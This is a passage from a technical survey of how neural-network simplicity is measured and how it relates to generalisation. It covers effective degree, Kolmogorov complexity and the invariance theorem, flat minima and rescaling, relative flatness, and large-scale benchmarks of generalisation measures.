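A probability as small as 2^−1000 can't be estimated by sampling random networks until one fits the data. The calculation instead uses the fact that the outputs of a very wide random network follow a joint normal distribution, called a Gaussian process, whose correlations depend only on the architecture and the inputs. The bound therefore doesn't depend on the optimiser, learning rate or batch size, which Zhang and Louis see as both a strength and a limitation. Small changes to the training procedure don't affect it, and it correctly orders MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 by difficulty. But it also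 stays the same when a better procedure lowers the test error, so it can't rank networks that share an architecture and a training set and differ only in how they were trained.

For the same reason, the bound can't reflect feature learning, which is how a network's internal representation of its inputs changes during training. In an infinitely wide network of this kind, the similarity between the internal responses to two images stays fixed during training. In ordinary networks it changes, and Mingard and colleagues cite work that links larger changes to simpler functions and better generalisation.

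The bound also applies to networks drawn at random from those that fit the training data, whereas people train networks by gradient descent. Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis (2021) found that random sampling and gradient descent choose functions with similar probabilities, for several architectures on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and film reviews. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* therefore claims to explain only why large networks generalise at all, not why one training recipe beats another. The difference between small and large batches, for example, can reach about 5%.

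### Measuring how the output bends

A measure of one particular trained network has to look at what that network does. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, measure how far its output departs from a straight line between data points:

1. Choose two inputs x₁ and x₂ at random from the data and blend them as αx₁ + (1−α)x₂, with α running from 0 to 1. For photographs, each blend looks like a double exposure.
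2. Run the network on a number of these blends and record its outputs.
3. Fit each output, as a function of α, with a weighted sum of Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family with one member for each degree 0, 1, 2 and so on. Higher-degree members oscillate more.
4. Multiply the size of each coefficient c_k by its degree k and add up the results.
5. Average over the outputs and over many pairs of inputs.

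The result is the effective degree:

$$\mathrm{ED} = \sum_{k} |c_k|\,k$$

If an output rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, its coefficients are 0.5 for degree 0 and 0.5 for degree 1, so its effective degree is 0.5. Adding a small ripple of degree 5 with coefficient 0.2 raises the effective degree to 1.5. The ripple is shallow, but it has a large effect because it bends often.

The effective degree is calculated only from a network's outputs, so reparameterising the network cannot change it. Doubling the outputs does change it, which a normalised version prevents by dividing by the sum of the coefficient sizes. Zhang and colleagues checked both versions by training small networks to reproduce polynomials of known degree, then repeating the exercise with every output doubled.

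| Degree of the target | Effective degree | Normalised | Effective degree, outputs doubled | Normalised, outputs doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 1.34 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 0.78 | 2.33 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 2.92 | 1.17 | 5.30 | 1.17 |

Both versions rank the three targets correctly. But without normalisation, doubling a degree-1 target makes it score higher than an undoubled degree-2 target. For real classifiers, Zhang and colleagues therefore use either the normalised version or output probabilities, which can't exceed 1.

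They also prove that if one polynomial has a higher degree than another, its average degree along enough random paths is also higher. This offers only limited support, since an image classifier is not a polynomial. The proof also assumes that the data spread through a full-dimensional region of the input space, which photographs hardly do.

### Effective degree against sharpness

To test whether effective degree predicts generalisation, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny, a small transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10. They trained each architecture three times with each of 27 combinations of batch size, learning rate and weight decay. They also used a set of CLIP models, which had been trained to match images with captions and then trained further on ImageNet. For each group of models, they computed how strongly the generalisation gap in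 accuracy correlated with effective degree, two versions of sharpness, and the norm of the weights.

On CIFAR-10, effective degree had the strongest positive correlation with the generalisation gap for both architectures. Sharpness was a weaker predictor, and the correlation for weight norm had the wrong sign, since networks with larger gaps tended to have smaller norms. On ImageNet, effective degree still correlated positively, but both versions of sharpness correlated negatively, so sharper networks tended to have smaller gaps.

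For each measure, Zhang and colleagues reported the best result over several variants. They computed effective degree in raw and normalised forms and, on ImageNet, with three settings for reducing the number of outputs. They computed sharpness with three or five sizes of weight change. Picking the best variant after seeing the generalisation gaps makes every measure look somewhat better than it would in a fresh test. The researchers also analysed ImageNet models trained with and without mixup separately, because mixup, which trains on blended images with blended labels, shifts both the gap and the measures. The same effective degree may therefore correspond to different gaps under different training recipes, and these tests do not compare its value across datasets.

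Effective degree also tracked the shift from memorising to generalising in a single network during grokking, when a network memorises its training data and only much later begins to generalise. The network was trained on 30% of the possible examples of division modulo 97. Effective degree rose while the network memorised, peaked near the point where its loss on new examples dropped, and then fell, whereas the weight norm kept growing and sharpness either fell early or fluctuated.

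### Penalising complicated functions

Effective degree has a gradient, so training can minimise it along with the usual loss. (The genetic search that Abudy and colleagues needed for exact code lengths is unnecessary here.) Zhang and colleagues added a multiple of the effective degree to the loss and usually also replaced the network's predictions at the two ends of each path with the true labels. Their results for ViT-Tiny on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs, were these:

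| Training method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard | 87.80% |
| Mixup | 88.83% |
| Penalty on sharpness | 87.85% |
| Effective-degree penalty, without true labels at the ends | 90.00% |
| Effective-degree penalty, with true labels at the ends | 90.82% |
| Effective-degree penalty, paths between images of random pixels | 87.31% |

The penalty raised a larger transformer's ImageNet accuracy from 71.37% to 72.76% with one training recipe and from 74.42% to 75.01% with a stronger one. It also improved CLIP models on ImageNet and five related test sets, and game-playing agents on new levels of four video games. On three language tasks, the gains were under one point, no larger than the variation between runs. Training took up to about twice as long with the penalty.

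This is better evidence than a correlation, because Zhang and colleagues changed effective degree and test accuracy changed with it. But the penalty also makes the network process blended photographs, which may itself help. The random-pixel result also suggests that a quantity can predict the gap quite well without being useful to reduce. Measuring effective degree between images of random noise only slightly weakened its correlation with the gap, yet penalising it there removed the entire benefit.

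The penalty did not help on a task with two valid cues. Zhang and colleagues joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck, so that either half was enough to predict the label. Networks trained with and without the penalty all reached about 99.9% accuracy. Their accuracy fell to about 48%, slightly worse than guessing, when the digit no longer matched the label, but randomising the photograph made no difference. Relying on the digit is the simpler solution, so a preference for simplicity does not push the network to learn to tell cars from trucks.

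### What the measures still depend on

Measuring the function removes the dependence on how its weights are stored, but function probability still depends on the distribution of the weights and on the architecture. The difference between σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8 shows the effect of the weight distribution. As for architecture, adding layers to a tanh network in the chaotic regime weakens its simplicity bias further, and a single unit gives XOR (1 if exactly one input is 1) a probability of zero, although a two-layer network can compute it.

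The input encoding also affects how likely each function is. If the single unit receives −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, the probability that it always outputs 0 falls from 27.7% to 10.8%. That is exactly the probability that it copies its first input, so the two simplest kinds of function become equally likely even though the task hasn't changed. The probability of AND rises from 1.5% to 4.4%. Lempel–Ziv complexity likewise depends on the order in which the 128 inputs are listed. Mingard and colleagues use ordinary counting order and argue that a more complicated order would take extra bits to describe.

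All these measures also evaluate functions on a particular set of inputs. For networks with seven binary inputs, that set contains every possible input. On MNIST it contains 1,000 images, so two networks that label those images identically count as the same function even if they disagree on every other image. Effective degree is measured along straight lines between data points, so a network could have a low effective degree and still behave erratically on photographs that lie on none of those lines.

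## Why measured simplicity depends on the encoding

Every measure of simplicity described so far depends on a choice that the data do not determine, such as a code for the weights, a training procedure or a distribution from which to draw the weights. A different choice can make a different function the simplest, and any function has a short description under some choice.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a small example. An unknown function turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into another number in that range. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and the task is to guess what it does to 0. Most people would guess f₁(x) = x, which leaves 0 unchanged. But another function fits the three examples just as well:

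$$f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19}$$

The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so f₂ agrees with f₁ there, but it turns 0 into 9. (Mod 19 means the remainder after division by 19.)

A code that lists polynomial coefficients seems to favour f₁, which is one of only 361 functions of the form a₁x + a₀ and so takes about 8.5 bits to specify. Specifying one of the 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less takes 17 bits. However, f₂ also belongs to a family of 361 functions, those of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. A code for that family describes f₂ in 8.5 bits and cannot describe f₁. The family looks rigged because Ebtekar and colleagues built it from f₂ after seeing the data, but if someone had chosen it beforehand, the Occam bound would hold for it just as it does for the straight lines.

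Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, proves that for any finite set of hypotheses that fit the data, and any ordering of them, some universal programming language gives them description lengths in that order.

### The invariance theorem

The standard defence of Kolmogorov complexity is that changing the language changes every length by a limited amount. Take two universal machines, U and V, and suppose the shortest program that outputs x on V is known. Put an interpreter for V, written for U, in front of that program, and the result is a program that outputs x on U. Therefore

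$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c$$

where c is the length of the interpreter. The interpreter is the same for every x, so c does not depend on x. The same argument works in the other direction, so the two complexities never differ by more than the longer of the two interpreters. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin found this result, the invariance theorem, independently between 1964 and 1966.

The theorem is useful when the lengths are much greater than c. Suppose each interpreter takes 2,000 bits, and on U hypothesis A takes 500 bits and hypothesis B takes 700. On V, A may take up to 2,500 bits and B only a few, so A's 200-bit advantage on U does not determine which is shorter on V. A is certain to remain shorter on V only if its advantage on U exceeds 4,000 bits, twice the constant.

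Extra bits loosen the Occam bound more when there is less data. With 60,000 training examples, 2,000 extra bits add 2.3 percentage points to the zero-error bound. With a million examples they add 0.14 points, and with 1,000 they add 139 points, which makes the bound vacuous for any hypothesis.

The constant c can be arbitrarily large. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to build a machine that works exactly like U, except that one very short program makes it run a long program that outputs a string of the builder's choice. The new machine is still universal. Kolmogorov thought that "reasonable" machines would disagree by hundreds of bits and not by tens of thousands, according to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008). This was a supposition, and it doesn't specify which machines are reasonable.

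If Kolmogorov was right, changing the description language can easily reverse small differences in description length but not large ones. The best prequential code for the CIFAR-10 labels takes 31,900 bits, while random labels almost always need about 166,000. A language could reverse that order only if its interpreter were long enough to contain most of the random labels. But in the compression study by Lotfi and colleagues, the code for CIFAR-10 is only about 800 bits shorter than the code for SVHN, an easier dataset, and in Abudy and colleagues' experiment the MDL objective shortened the description of the network for two kinds of brackets by 252 bits. Differences of a few hundred bits may reflect the choice of code more than the networks.

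### Flat minima as short descriptions

Flatness once seemed to offer a measure of description length that didn't depend on a choice of encoding. A minimum is a setting of the weights from which no small change lowers the training loss. It is flat if small changes to the weights raise the loss only a little, and sharp if they raise it a lot. In *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) argued that flat minima correspond to simple networks, because their weights can be specified to low precision and so in fewer bits.

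A weight that can be off by 0.1 needs two fewer decimal digits than one that can be off by only 0.001, which saves about 6.6 bits. Weights at a flat minimum need less precision, so by the MDL principle the network should overfit less there. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed an algorithm that looks for weights that give low training error and require little precision. They saw it as an advantage that the method did not depend on a well-chosen prior over the weights.

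### Rescaling the weights

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, replied that flatness can change while the network's function stays the same. The smallest case is a single ReLU unit with one incoming weight, w₁, and one outgoing weight, w₂. If the only training example has input 1 and label 1, the loss for positive w₁ is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$$

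Every pair of positive weights whose product is 1 fits the example perfectly, and all such pairs give the same output for every possible input. The usual way to measure sharpness is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss. For these pairs it is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & 1 \\ 1 & w_1^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The Hessian's largest eigenvalue, the curvature in the steepest direction, is w₁² + w₂². It is 2 at weights (1, 1), 100.01 at (10, 0.1) and about a million at (1000, 0.001), although the test error is the same at all three.

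The same trick works on whole layers of any deep ReLU network. Dinh and colleagues prove that every minimum with non-zero curvature has an equivalent one with arbitrarily large curvature. Another definition measures flatness by the volume of the connected region with nearly the same loss. The equivalent weights stretch out to infinity, so this volume is infinite and every minimum counts as equally flat. More general changes of coordinates make these measures even less reliable. Weight normalisation, a common technique, stores a group of weights as a length and a direction, and under it each minimum has both extremely flat and extremely sharp equivalents.

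Rescaling the layers can change how many bits the weights need without changing the function. In the example, suppose the product w₁w₂ may be off by 0.1. At (1, 1), each weight can move by about 0.1. At (10, 0.1), w₁ can move by 1 but w₂ by only 0.01, so w₁ needs one decimal place fewer and w₂ needs one more. The total precision stays the same only because the two layers have equally many weights. If the first layer had 1,000 weights and the second had 10, multiplying the first layer's weights by 10 and dividing the second's by 10 would save 990 decimal digits, or about 3,290 bits.

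The saving appears only because the count ignores how large the weights are. A full code has to cover their size as well as their precision. Under Hinton and van Camp's noisy-weight code, with a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the weights (1, 1) with noise of 0.1 on each take 6.7 bits. The weights (10, 0.1) with noise of 1 and 0.01 take 78 bits, nearly all of them for the large weight. Both pairs compute the same function, so the sender can transmit (1, 1) even if training found (10, 0.1), and the function has a short description under this prior either way. Under a prior that expects first-layer weights near 10, (10, 0.1) would have the shorter code.

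Dinh and colleagues trace the problem to this step. The bits-back argument turns the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the noisy weights and the prior into a code length. This divergence stays the same when both distributions move to new coordinates together. Flatness drops the prior and keeps only the noise, so it depends on the choice of coordinates, which is implicitly a choice of code.

This rules out flatness as a definition of simplicity, but flatness could still be a sign of it. Ordinary training from small random weights is unlikely to reach weights like (1000, 0.001), and Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that, among the minima that standard training finds, those that generalise well tend to be flatter.

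### Flatness measures that survive rescaling

One fix is to measure each weight's tolerance relative to its size. In the example, w₁ and w₂ can each move by 10% at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). This amounts to giving each weight's precision in significant digits instead of decimal places.

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, turn the idea into a measure for one chosen layer of a network:

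$$\kappa = \sum_{s,s'} \langle w_s, w_{s'} \rangle \, \mathrm{Tr}(H_{s,s'})$$

Here w_s is the list of weights going into neuron s of that layer, and the angle brackets denote the dot product. H_{s,s'} holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights of neurons s and s', and Tr is the sum of its diagonal entries. When rescaling multiplies the weights by 10, the dot products grow by a factor of 100 and the second derivatives shrink by the same factor, so κ stays the same. For the first layer of the two-weight network, κ is w₁² times w₂², which is 1 at every minimum. Some rescalings of single neurons in the layer below still change κ unless one first standardises that layer's outputs.

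Their theory also explains why such a measure might predict generalisation. Changing a layer's weights by a small proportion has the same effect on the output as changing the layer's inputs by a matching proportion. A network that is flat in this relative sense therefore gives nearly the same answers for points close to its training examples in the network's own representation. This helps test error if those nearby points have the same labels as the training examples and the training examples are representative of the data.

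Petzka and colleagues used artificial data to test the condition on labels, with 100 random datasets of 500 examples per setting. When the two classes were well separated, so that neighbouring points shared a label, relative flatness correlated with the generalisation gap. As they moved the classes closer together, the correlation weakened and eventually disappeared.

They also trained LeNet5, a small convolutional network, to 110 different minima on CIFAR-10 by varying the initial weights, learning rate, batch size and optimiser. Relative flatness correlated more strongly with the generalisation gap than four other measures did: the trace of the Hessian, a PAC-Bayes version of flatness, the norm of the weights, and the Fisher–Rao norm. The Fisher–Rao norm had the weakest correlation, although it was the only one of the four that rescaling cannot change, so invariance makes a measure well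 defined but does not by itself make it predictive.

Relative flatness gives a weak guarantee. The bound shrinks with the number of examples n as n^(−2/(4+m)), where m is the number of features the layer receives. With 100 features, ten times as much data tightens it by about 4%. The measure also still depends on the choice of layer, and its link to test error relies on the assumption that nearby points share labels.

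### The missing theorem

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn base a wider objection on this dependence on the encoding. The classical guarantees rest on the capacity of a class of functions, which, unlike its number of parameters, does not depend on how the functions are written down. The class of curves sin(αx) has one parameter but infinite capacity, because α can be chosen to reproduce any labelling of any number of well-placed points. Conversely, a class of low capacity may consist entirely of functions with long descriptions, as Shalizi's list of rules does.

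Researchers can follow the classical advice to use a simple hypothesis class without believing that the world is simple. If the class is a bad match for the task, the training error will be high and they will notice.

Sterkenburg and colleagues find three steps in the newer explanations of why interpolating networks generalise:

1. Training has a built-in preference among the many functions that fit the data.
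2. This preference is for simple functions, in the sense of low norm, smoothness or low Kolmogorov complexity.
3. Such a preference is good for generalisation.

They object to the last step and know of no theorem that supports it. They also think one is unlikely, since the simplicity of a single function depends on the language used to describe it. Preferring functions that are simple in a particular language is therefore a substantive assumption about the task.

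Sterkenburg and colleagues answer the natural counterexample, the Occam bound, by pointing out that compression bounds are tight only if the networks that fit the data also have short descriptions under the chosen prior. Lotfi and colleagues justify this condition by the large amount of structure in real datasets, but Sterkenburg and colleagues think this assumption itself needs an explanation.

### What a code fixed in advance secures

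The Occam bound applies to any network that fits the data and has a short description under a code fixed beforehand, whether or not real tasks are simple.

The choice of code also matters less in practice than the f₁ and f₂ example suggests. A researcher who can't decide between codes can list them all beforehand and start each description with a number that identifies the code used. This adds about 10 bits to every description for 1,000 codes and about 20 for a million. These added bits are the constant in the invariance theorem. With 60,000 examples, 20 bits raise the zero-error bound by about 0.02 percentage points. The method doesn't help if all the listed codes are bad, or if someone invents a code after looking at the trained network.

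The classical theory also relies on assumptions about the task when it comes to actual performance. Sterkenburg and colleagues concede that a small class may contain no good function, and that choosing the right class is a matter of judgement. Ebtekar and colleagues make the more general point that theory can guarantee against overfitting or underfitting, but apparently not both at once. The straight lines and the family built around f₂ are equally small, so capacity gives no reason to prefer either.

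With a small class, the researcher knows before training that the generalisation gap will be small, whereas with the Occam bound, the researcher finds out only afterwards, by measuring the description length of the trained network. The bound can explain why a particular network has low error, but not why training keeps producing such networks on photographs, text and sound, so the objection still holds on that point.

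### Codes for Transformers

Another reply is to look for a code for networks that is as good as any other, up to a constant. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) prove that such codes exist for Transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

A compiler that turns programs into Transformer weights can be used to build a network that imitates a universal machine. Most of the network's weights act as an interpreter and never change. The program is stored in a sequence of adjustable vectors placed before the input, like a prompt. More layers let the program run for longer, and a longer sequence gives it more memory. If a prior assigns |z| bits to the network running a program z of length |z|, the resulting description length of a function is close to its Kolmogorov complexity, as long as the network is large enough to run the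 shortest program.

That code has little practical use, since few people want a Transformer that imitates a Turing machine step by step. But Shaw and colleagues show that a more ordinary code has the same property. It is a version of Hinton and van Camp's noisy weights with a learned mixture of normal distributions as the prior. Groups of weights share one prior, and all layers share the same weights. Gradient descent can minimise the code length.

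The details of such a code can change the guarantee by far more than a constant. Without weight sharing and without a way to count only the part of the prompt in use, the guarantee grows with the size of the network instead of the length of the program. If the program is stored in the ordinary weight matrices instead of the prompt, the best guarantee Shaw and colleagues offer grows with the square of the program's length.

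The noisy-weight code was tested on parity, the task of deciding whether a string has an odd or even number of ones. The networks had to handle strings longer than those in training.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the network | Bits for the training labels | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | not measured | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
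| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The measure of simplicity ranked the two networks correctly, since the one that solved the task has a description about 3,200 times shorter than the one that did not. However, the optimiser never found the simpler network. In a smaller experiment, Shaw and colleagues traced a similar failure to the learned prior, which collapsed to a single broad peak instead of forming several narrow ones around a few shared weight values. The comparison between the two networks covers only one task and one hand-made solution, but Hinton and van Camp also had trouble minimising description length directly, as did Abudy and colleagues.

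The proof still leaves a choice of encoding. Infinitely many codes meet the definition, and each is optimal up to a constant that varies between codes. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that the constant becomes negligible only as datasets grow more complex, and that the definition restricts the description lengths of only some of the functions a fixed-size Transformer can compute.

### Weight norm and program length

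Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, reaches a similar result for the weight norm, which ordinary training with weight decay already reduces. Musat considers networks that apply the same block over and over until they decide to stop, with every weight a multiple of some fixed step δ, and proves that as functions become more complex

$$\min_{\theta} \frac{\|\theta\|_p^p}{\delta^p} \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

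The left side is the smallest sum of the weights' sizes, each raised to the power p, among all networks that compute f. When p = 2, weight decay penalises this sum. The sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1.

The logarithm comes from recording the positions of the non-zero weights. Each non-zero weight adds at least δ^p to the sum, so a small sum means few non-zero weights. Writing down a network with N of them takes about N log₂ N bits, because the position of each must be recorded. Conversely, a program can be stored in the pattern of zeros and non-zeros in a large matrix, where the position of each non-zero weight encodes about log₂ N bits. Rescaling cannot affect the result, because the result uses the smallest sum among all networks that compute the same function. In the two-weight example, the smallest value of w₁² + w₂² is 2, at (1, 1), which is also the flattest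 of the equivalent minima.

Like the invariance theorem, this result is informative only when programs are very long. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights, but the construction in Musat's proof uses about 375,000. For a trillion bits, the construction still uses about twice as many as the formula. It does not work for a program of 10,000 bits, which is about the length of Lotfi and colleagues' code for a CIFAR-10 network. Better constructions may exist, but the theorem does not show that weight norm ranks networks of this size by their program length.

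Musat's theorem also assumes that training finds the global minimum, which gradient descent does not guarantee, and that the strength of the weight decay suits the complexity of the task, which nobody knows beforehand. Under those conditions, minimising loss plus weight decay compresses the data almost as well as possible. The theorem does not cover ordinary image classifiers, because they run a fixed number of layers instead of looping.

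Musat also asked whether random weights favour short programs, as function probability would suggest, and found mostly negative results for these looped networks. As the network grows, independent random weights give either almost no small-norm networks or almost only networks that never output anything. So in looped networks, a close match between the smallest norm and the shortest program doesn't by itself mean that random weights favour simple functions.

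### Simplicity from a given starting point

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity has no absolute meaning and ask how short a description is for someone who already has certain information. The text of *Hamlet* takes many thousands of bits to write out, but a reader who owns a copy needs only a few words to identify it. They use the term "information vantage point" for everything a learner has access to, and represent it as a long tape of data, q, that programs can read. If another programming language would give shorter descriptions, the tape can include its interpreter, and a program then needs only a pointer to use it.

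Their main theorem concerns Solomonoff induction, which predicts by averaging over all programs, with more weight on shorter ones. Up to a constant, its extra loss compared with any rival predictor on the same data is at most the information about the data that the rival's program contains and the tape does not. A rival can therefore do much better only if its program already contains information about the data. This also breaks the symmetry between f₁ and f₂. From an ordinary human point of view, a short program can settle on f₁ after the first example, but a program that singles out f₂ before receiving all three examples would have to contain the equivalent of those examples.

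This seems the best available answer to which language to use, because the choice is no longer a matter of taste. It also fits the tighter CIFAR-10 bound that Lotfi and colleagues obtained by starting from a network trained on ImageNet, which in these terms is part of Bob's vantage point.

But the method is not computable, and the theorem compares predictors with one another without guaranteeing that any of them will do well. It also doesn't establish whether trained networks behave like Solomonoff induction. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that, in wide networks, disproportionately large regions of weight space correspond to functions that much narrower networks can compute. They say it is not yet known whether this extends to all short programs, or what it implies for practical training.

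Nobody has yet shown why ordinary tasks have short solutions in the languages that networks favour. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss three possible answers. The world itself may be simple, though they consider this too sweeping to explain much. People may collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. Finally, networks' preference for simple functions may suit some kinds of data and not others. For this last answer they cite Teney and colleagues, who trace the preference to the ReLU units in standard networks. They find such networks close to optimal for classifying images but poorly suited to other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.

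## Tests within one dataset and across datasets

Every measure of simplicity depends on the choice of code, so researchers have to judge the measures partly by how well they predict generalisation. Most of the large studies rank networks trained on a single dataset and don't test whether a measure also orders datasets by difficulty. They also mostly test norms, sharpness and PAC-Bayes quantities, which are stand-ins for description length.

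### Ten thousand networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues ran the first large-scale comparison of generalisation measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, varying batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser, and computed about 40 measures for each network. They stopped every network at the same training loss, so that none had fitted its training data much better than the others.

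They scored the measures with Kendall's rank correlation, τ. For every pair of networks, they checked whether the one with the larger value of the measure also had the larger generalisation gap:

$$\tau = \frac{(\text{pairs in the same order}) - (\text{pairs in the opposite order})}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Four networks make six pairs. If a measure orders five of them correctly, τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. For a measure unrelated to the gap, τ is about zero.

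A high τ over a mixed collection of networks can mislead. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) gives the example of a measure that ranks networks correctly when they differ in learning rate but randomly when they differ in batch size. Pooling the two groups can still give a high τ. For their own networks, Jiang and colleagues calculated τ = 0.362 for a "measure" that was just the network's depth, with ties broken at random, which means that it ordered 68% of the pairs correctly.

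They therefore also computed τ within small groups of networks that differed in a single setting, such as the learning rate. They averaged τ over all the groups for each setting, then over the seven settings. On this "granulated" score, the depth measure dropped to 0.11, because it scored zero for six of the seven settings.

Measures based on sharpness did best overall. They include PAC-Bayes quantities that depend on how much noise the weights tolerate, and these are closely related to Hinton and van Camp's noisy-weight code. Many norm-based measures did badly, and some correlated negatively with the generalisation gap. The worst included a bound that multiplies the layers' spectral norms (the most each layer can stretch its input). Networks that were more complex by this measure tended to have smaller gaps.

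Even a consistent correlation doesn't show that a measure explains generalisation, since changing the learning rate might lower both the measure and the generalisation gap without one affecting the other. Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the measure still carries information about the gap once the hyperparameters are known. They described their controls as only a small step towards finding causes.

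### The worst case instead of the average

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) objected to averaging a measure's scores across settings, because a high average can hide a consistent failure. Suppose a measure always orders networks correctly when any one of six settings changes, but always gets the order backwards when the seventh, width, changes. It scores 1 on each of the six and −1 on width, so its average is 5/7, or about 0.71, but a theory built on it would be wrong about width every time.

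Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with different widths, depths, learning rates and training-set sizes, the last of which Jiang and colleagues had not varied. They compared 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments and judged each measure by its worst result under any change of settings. By this standard, no measure beat a coin flip, because each had some change of settings for which it always predicted the wrong direction of change in generalisation.

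The results were more varied when only one setting changed at a time. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of training on more data. None reliably predicted the effects of width and depth, though some PAC-Bayes measures worked in a large share of cases. Norm-based measures were the best at predicting the effect of the learning rate, despite their poor averages in the earlier study.

Judging a measure by its worst case is very strict, because one odd group of experiments can decide the score. Dziugaite and colleagues treat the result as the start of an analysis, and they don't expect any theory to hold under every change. Their example is the support vector machine, a linear classifier with the smallest weights that separate two classes by a fixed margin. The norm of those weights can predict test error, because small weights suffice when the classes are far apart. But doubling the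 weights after training makes the norm-based bound worse without changing any predicted label. The norm reflects how the data and the training rule interact, so it can be informative only while the rule stays the same.

The same doubt about pooled scores applies to the high correlation between prequential regret and the generalisation gap on CIFAR-10, which pools 27 combinations of settings. It is also a reason for caution about the correlations for effective degree.

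### Sharpness in larger networks

Sharpness did well in 2019 on small convolutional networks and small images. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested whether this success extended to newer networks, mostly transformers. They used adaptive sharpness, which lets each weight move only in proportion to its size:

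$$S = \max_{|\delta_i| \,\le\, \rho |w_i|} L(w+\delta) - L(w)$$

Here L is the training loss on a small batch of examples, δ is the change to the weights, and ρ sets how far they may move. With ρ = 0.002, each weight can move by up to 0.2% of its value. The two-weight network from the last section then has the same sharpness at (1, 1) as at (1000, 0.001), so the rescaling objection of Dinh and colleagues doesn't apply.

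Their largest test used 56 vision transformers that another group had trained on ImageNet with different amounts of weight decay, data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) and dropout. Test error varied widely, from 21.8% to 37.2%. When they measured sharpness without first putting the networks' outputs on a common scale, its rank correlation with test error was negative, meaning that the flattest networks tended to have the highest test error. With the outputs on a common scale, the correlation was close to zero. Sharpness then separated the networks trained with dropout or a similar technique from those trained without, but the two groups did not differ consistently in test error.

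On three harder test sets, which include sketches and artistic renderings of ImageNet objects, the correlation was again negative in several cases. The researchers also measured the sharpness of CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet and of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned on sentence pairs. Across these experiments, sharpness followed training settings such as the learning rate more closely than it followed test error. Because a higher learning rate lowers test error in some set-ups and raises it in others, the sign of the correlation also varied between set-ups.

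Andriushchenko and colleagues also looked for a weaker relationship, in which the flattest networks generalise well even if some sharp ones do too, but they did not find that either. Their analysis of a simple model, in which they knew what determined generalisation, suggests that the right definition of sharpness depends on the data.

Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied two-layer ReLU networks in theory and experiment in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. They found that whether flatness implies generalisation depends on the architecture and data distribution. In some cases, flatness provably implies generalisation. In others, some of the flattest networks fail to generalise, and so do the networks found by algorithms that minimise sharpness. In a third group, some of the flattest networks fail to generalise but the algorithms still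 find ones that do, so something besides flatness must explain their success.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found a pattern that may explain some of the conflicting signs. They trained ResNet, VGG and ViT image classifiers on CIFAR and TinyImageNet, with and without weight decay, data augmentation and SAM, a training method designed to find flat minima. They measured sharpness in three ways, including Petzka and colleagues' relative flatness.

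Among networks trained without augmentation and SAM, flatter ones had smaller generalisation gaps. Among networks trained with them, flatter ones had no such advantage. Comparing the two groups reversed the relationship, because the regularised networks were often sharper and still generalised better. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. The correlation that Petzka and colleagues found on 110 CIFAR-10 networks could therefore have the opposite sign elsewhere.

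Mason-Williams and colleagues interpret sharpness as a sign of how complex the learned function is. On simple artificial data, they moved the boundary between the classes closer to the examples, and the trained networks became sharper while still classifying everything correctly. This fits the MDL interpretation of flatness, because a tight boundary needs precise weights. The extra precision does no harm if the task requires it. But for image classifiers, they infer the function's complexity mainly from its sharpness, so their interpretation remains untested on those networks.

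Output scale may explain part of the pattern. Once a network fits its training data, adaptive sharpness keeps falling as the scale of its outputs grows. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that this happens even in a linear model. Weight decay limits the scale, so an unregularised network may look flatter only because its predictions are more confident.

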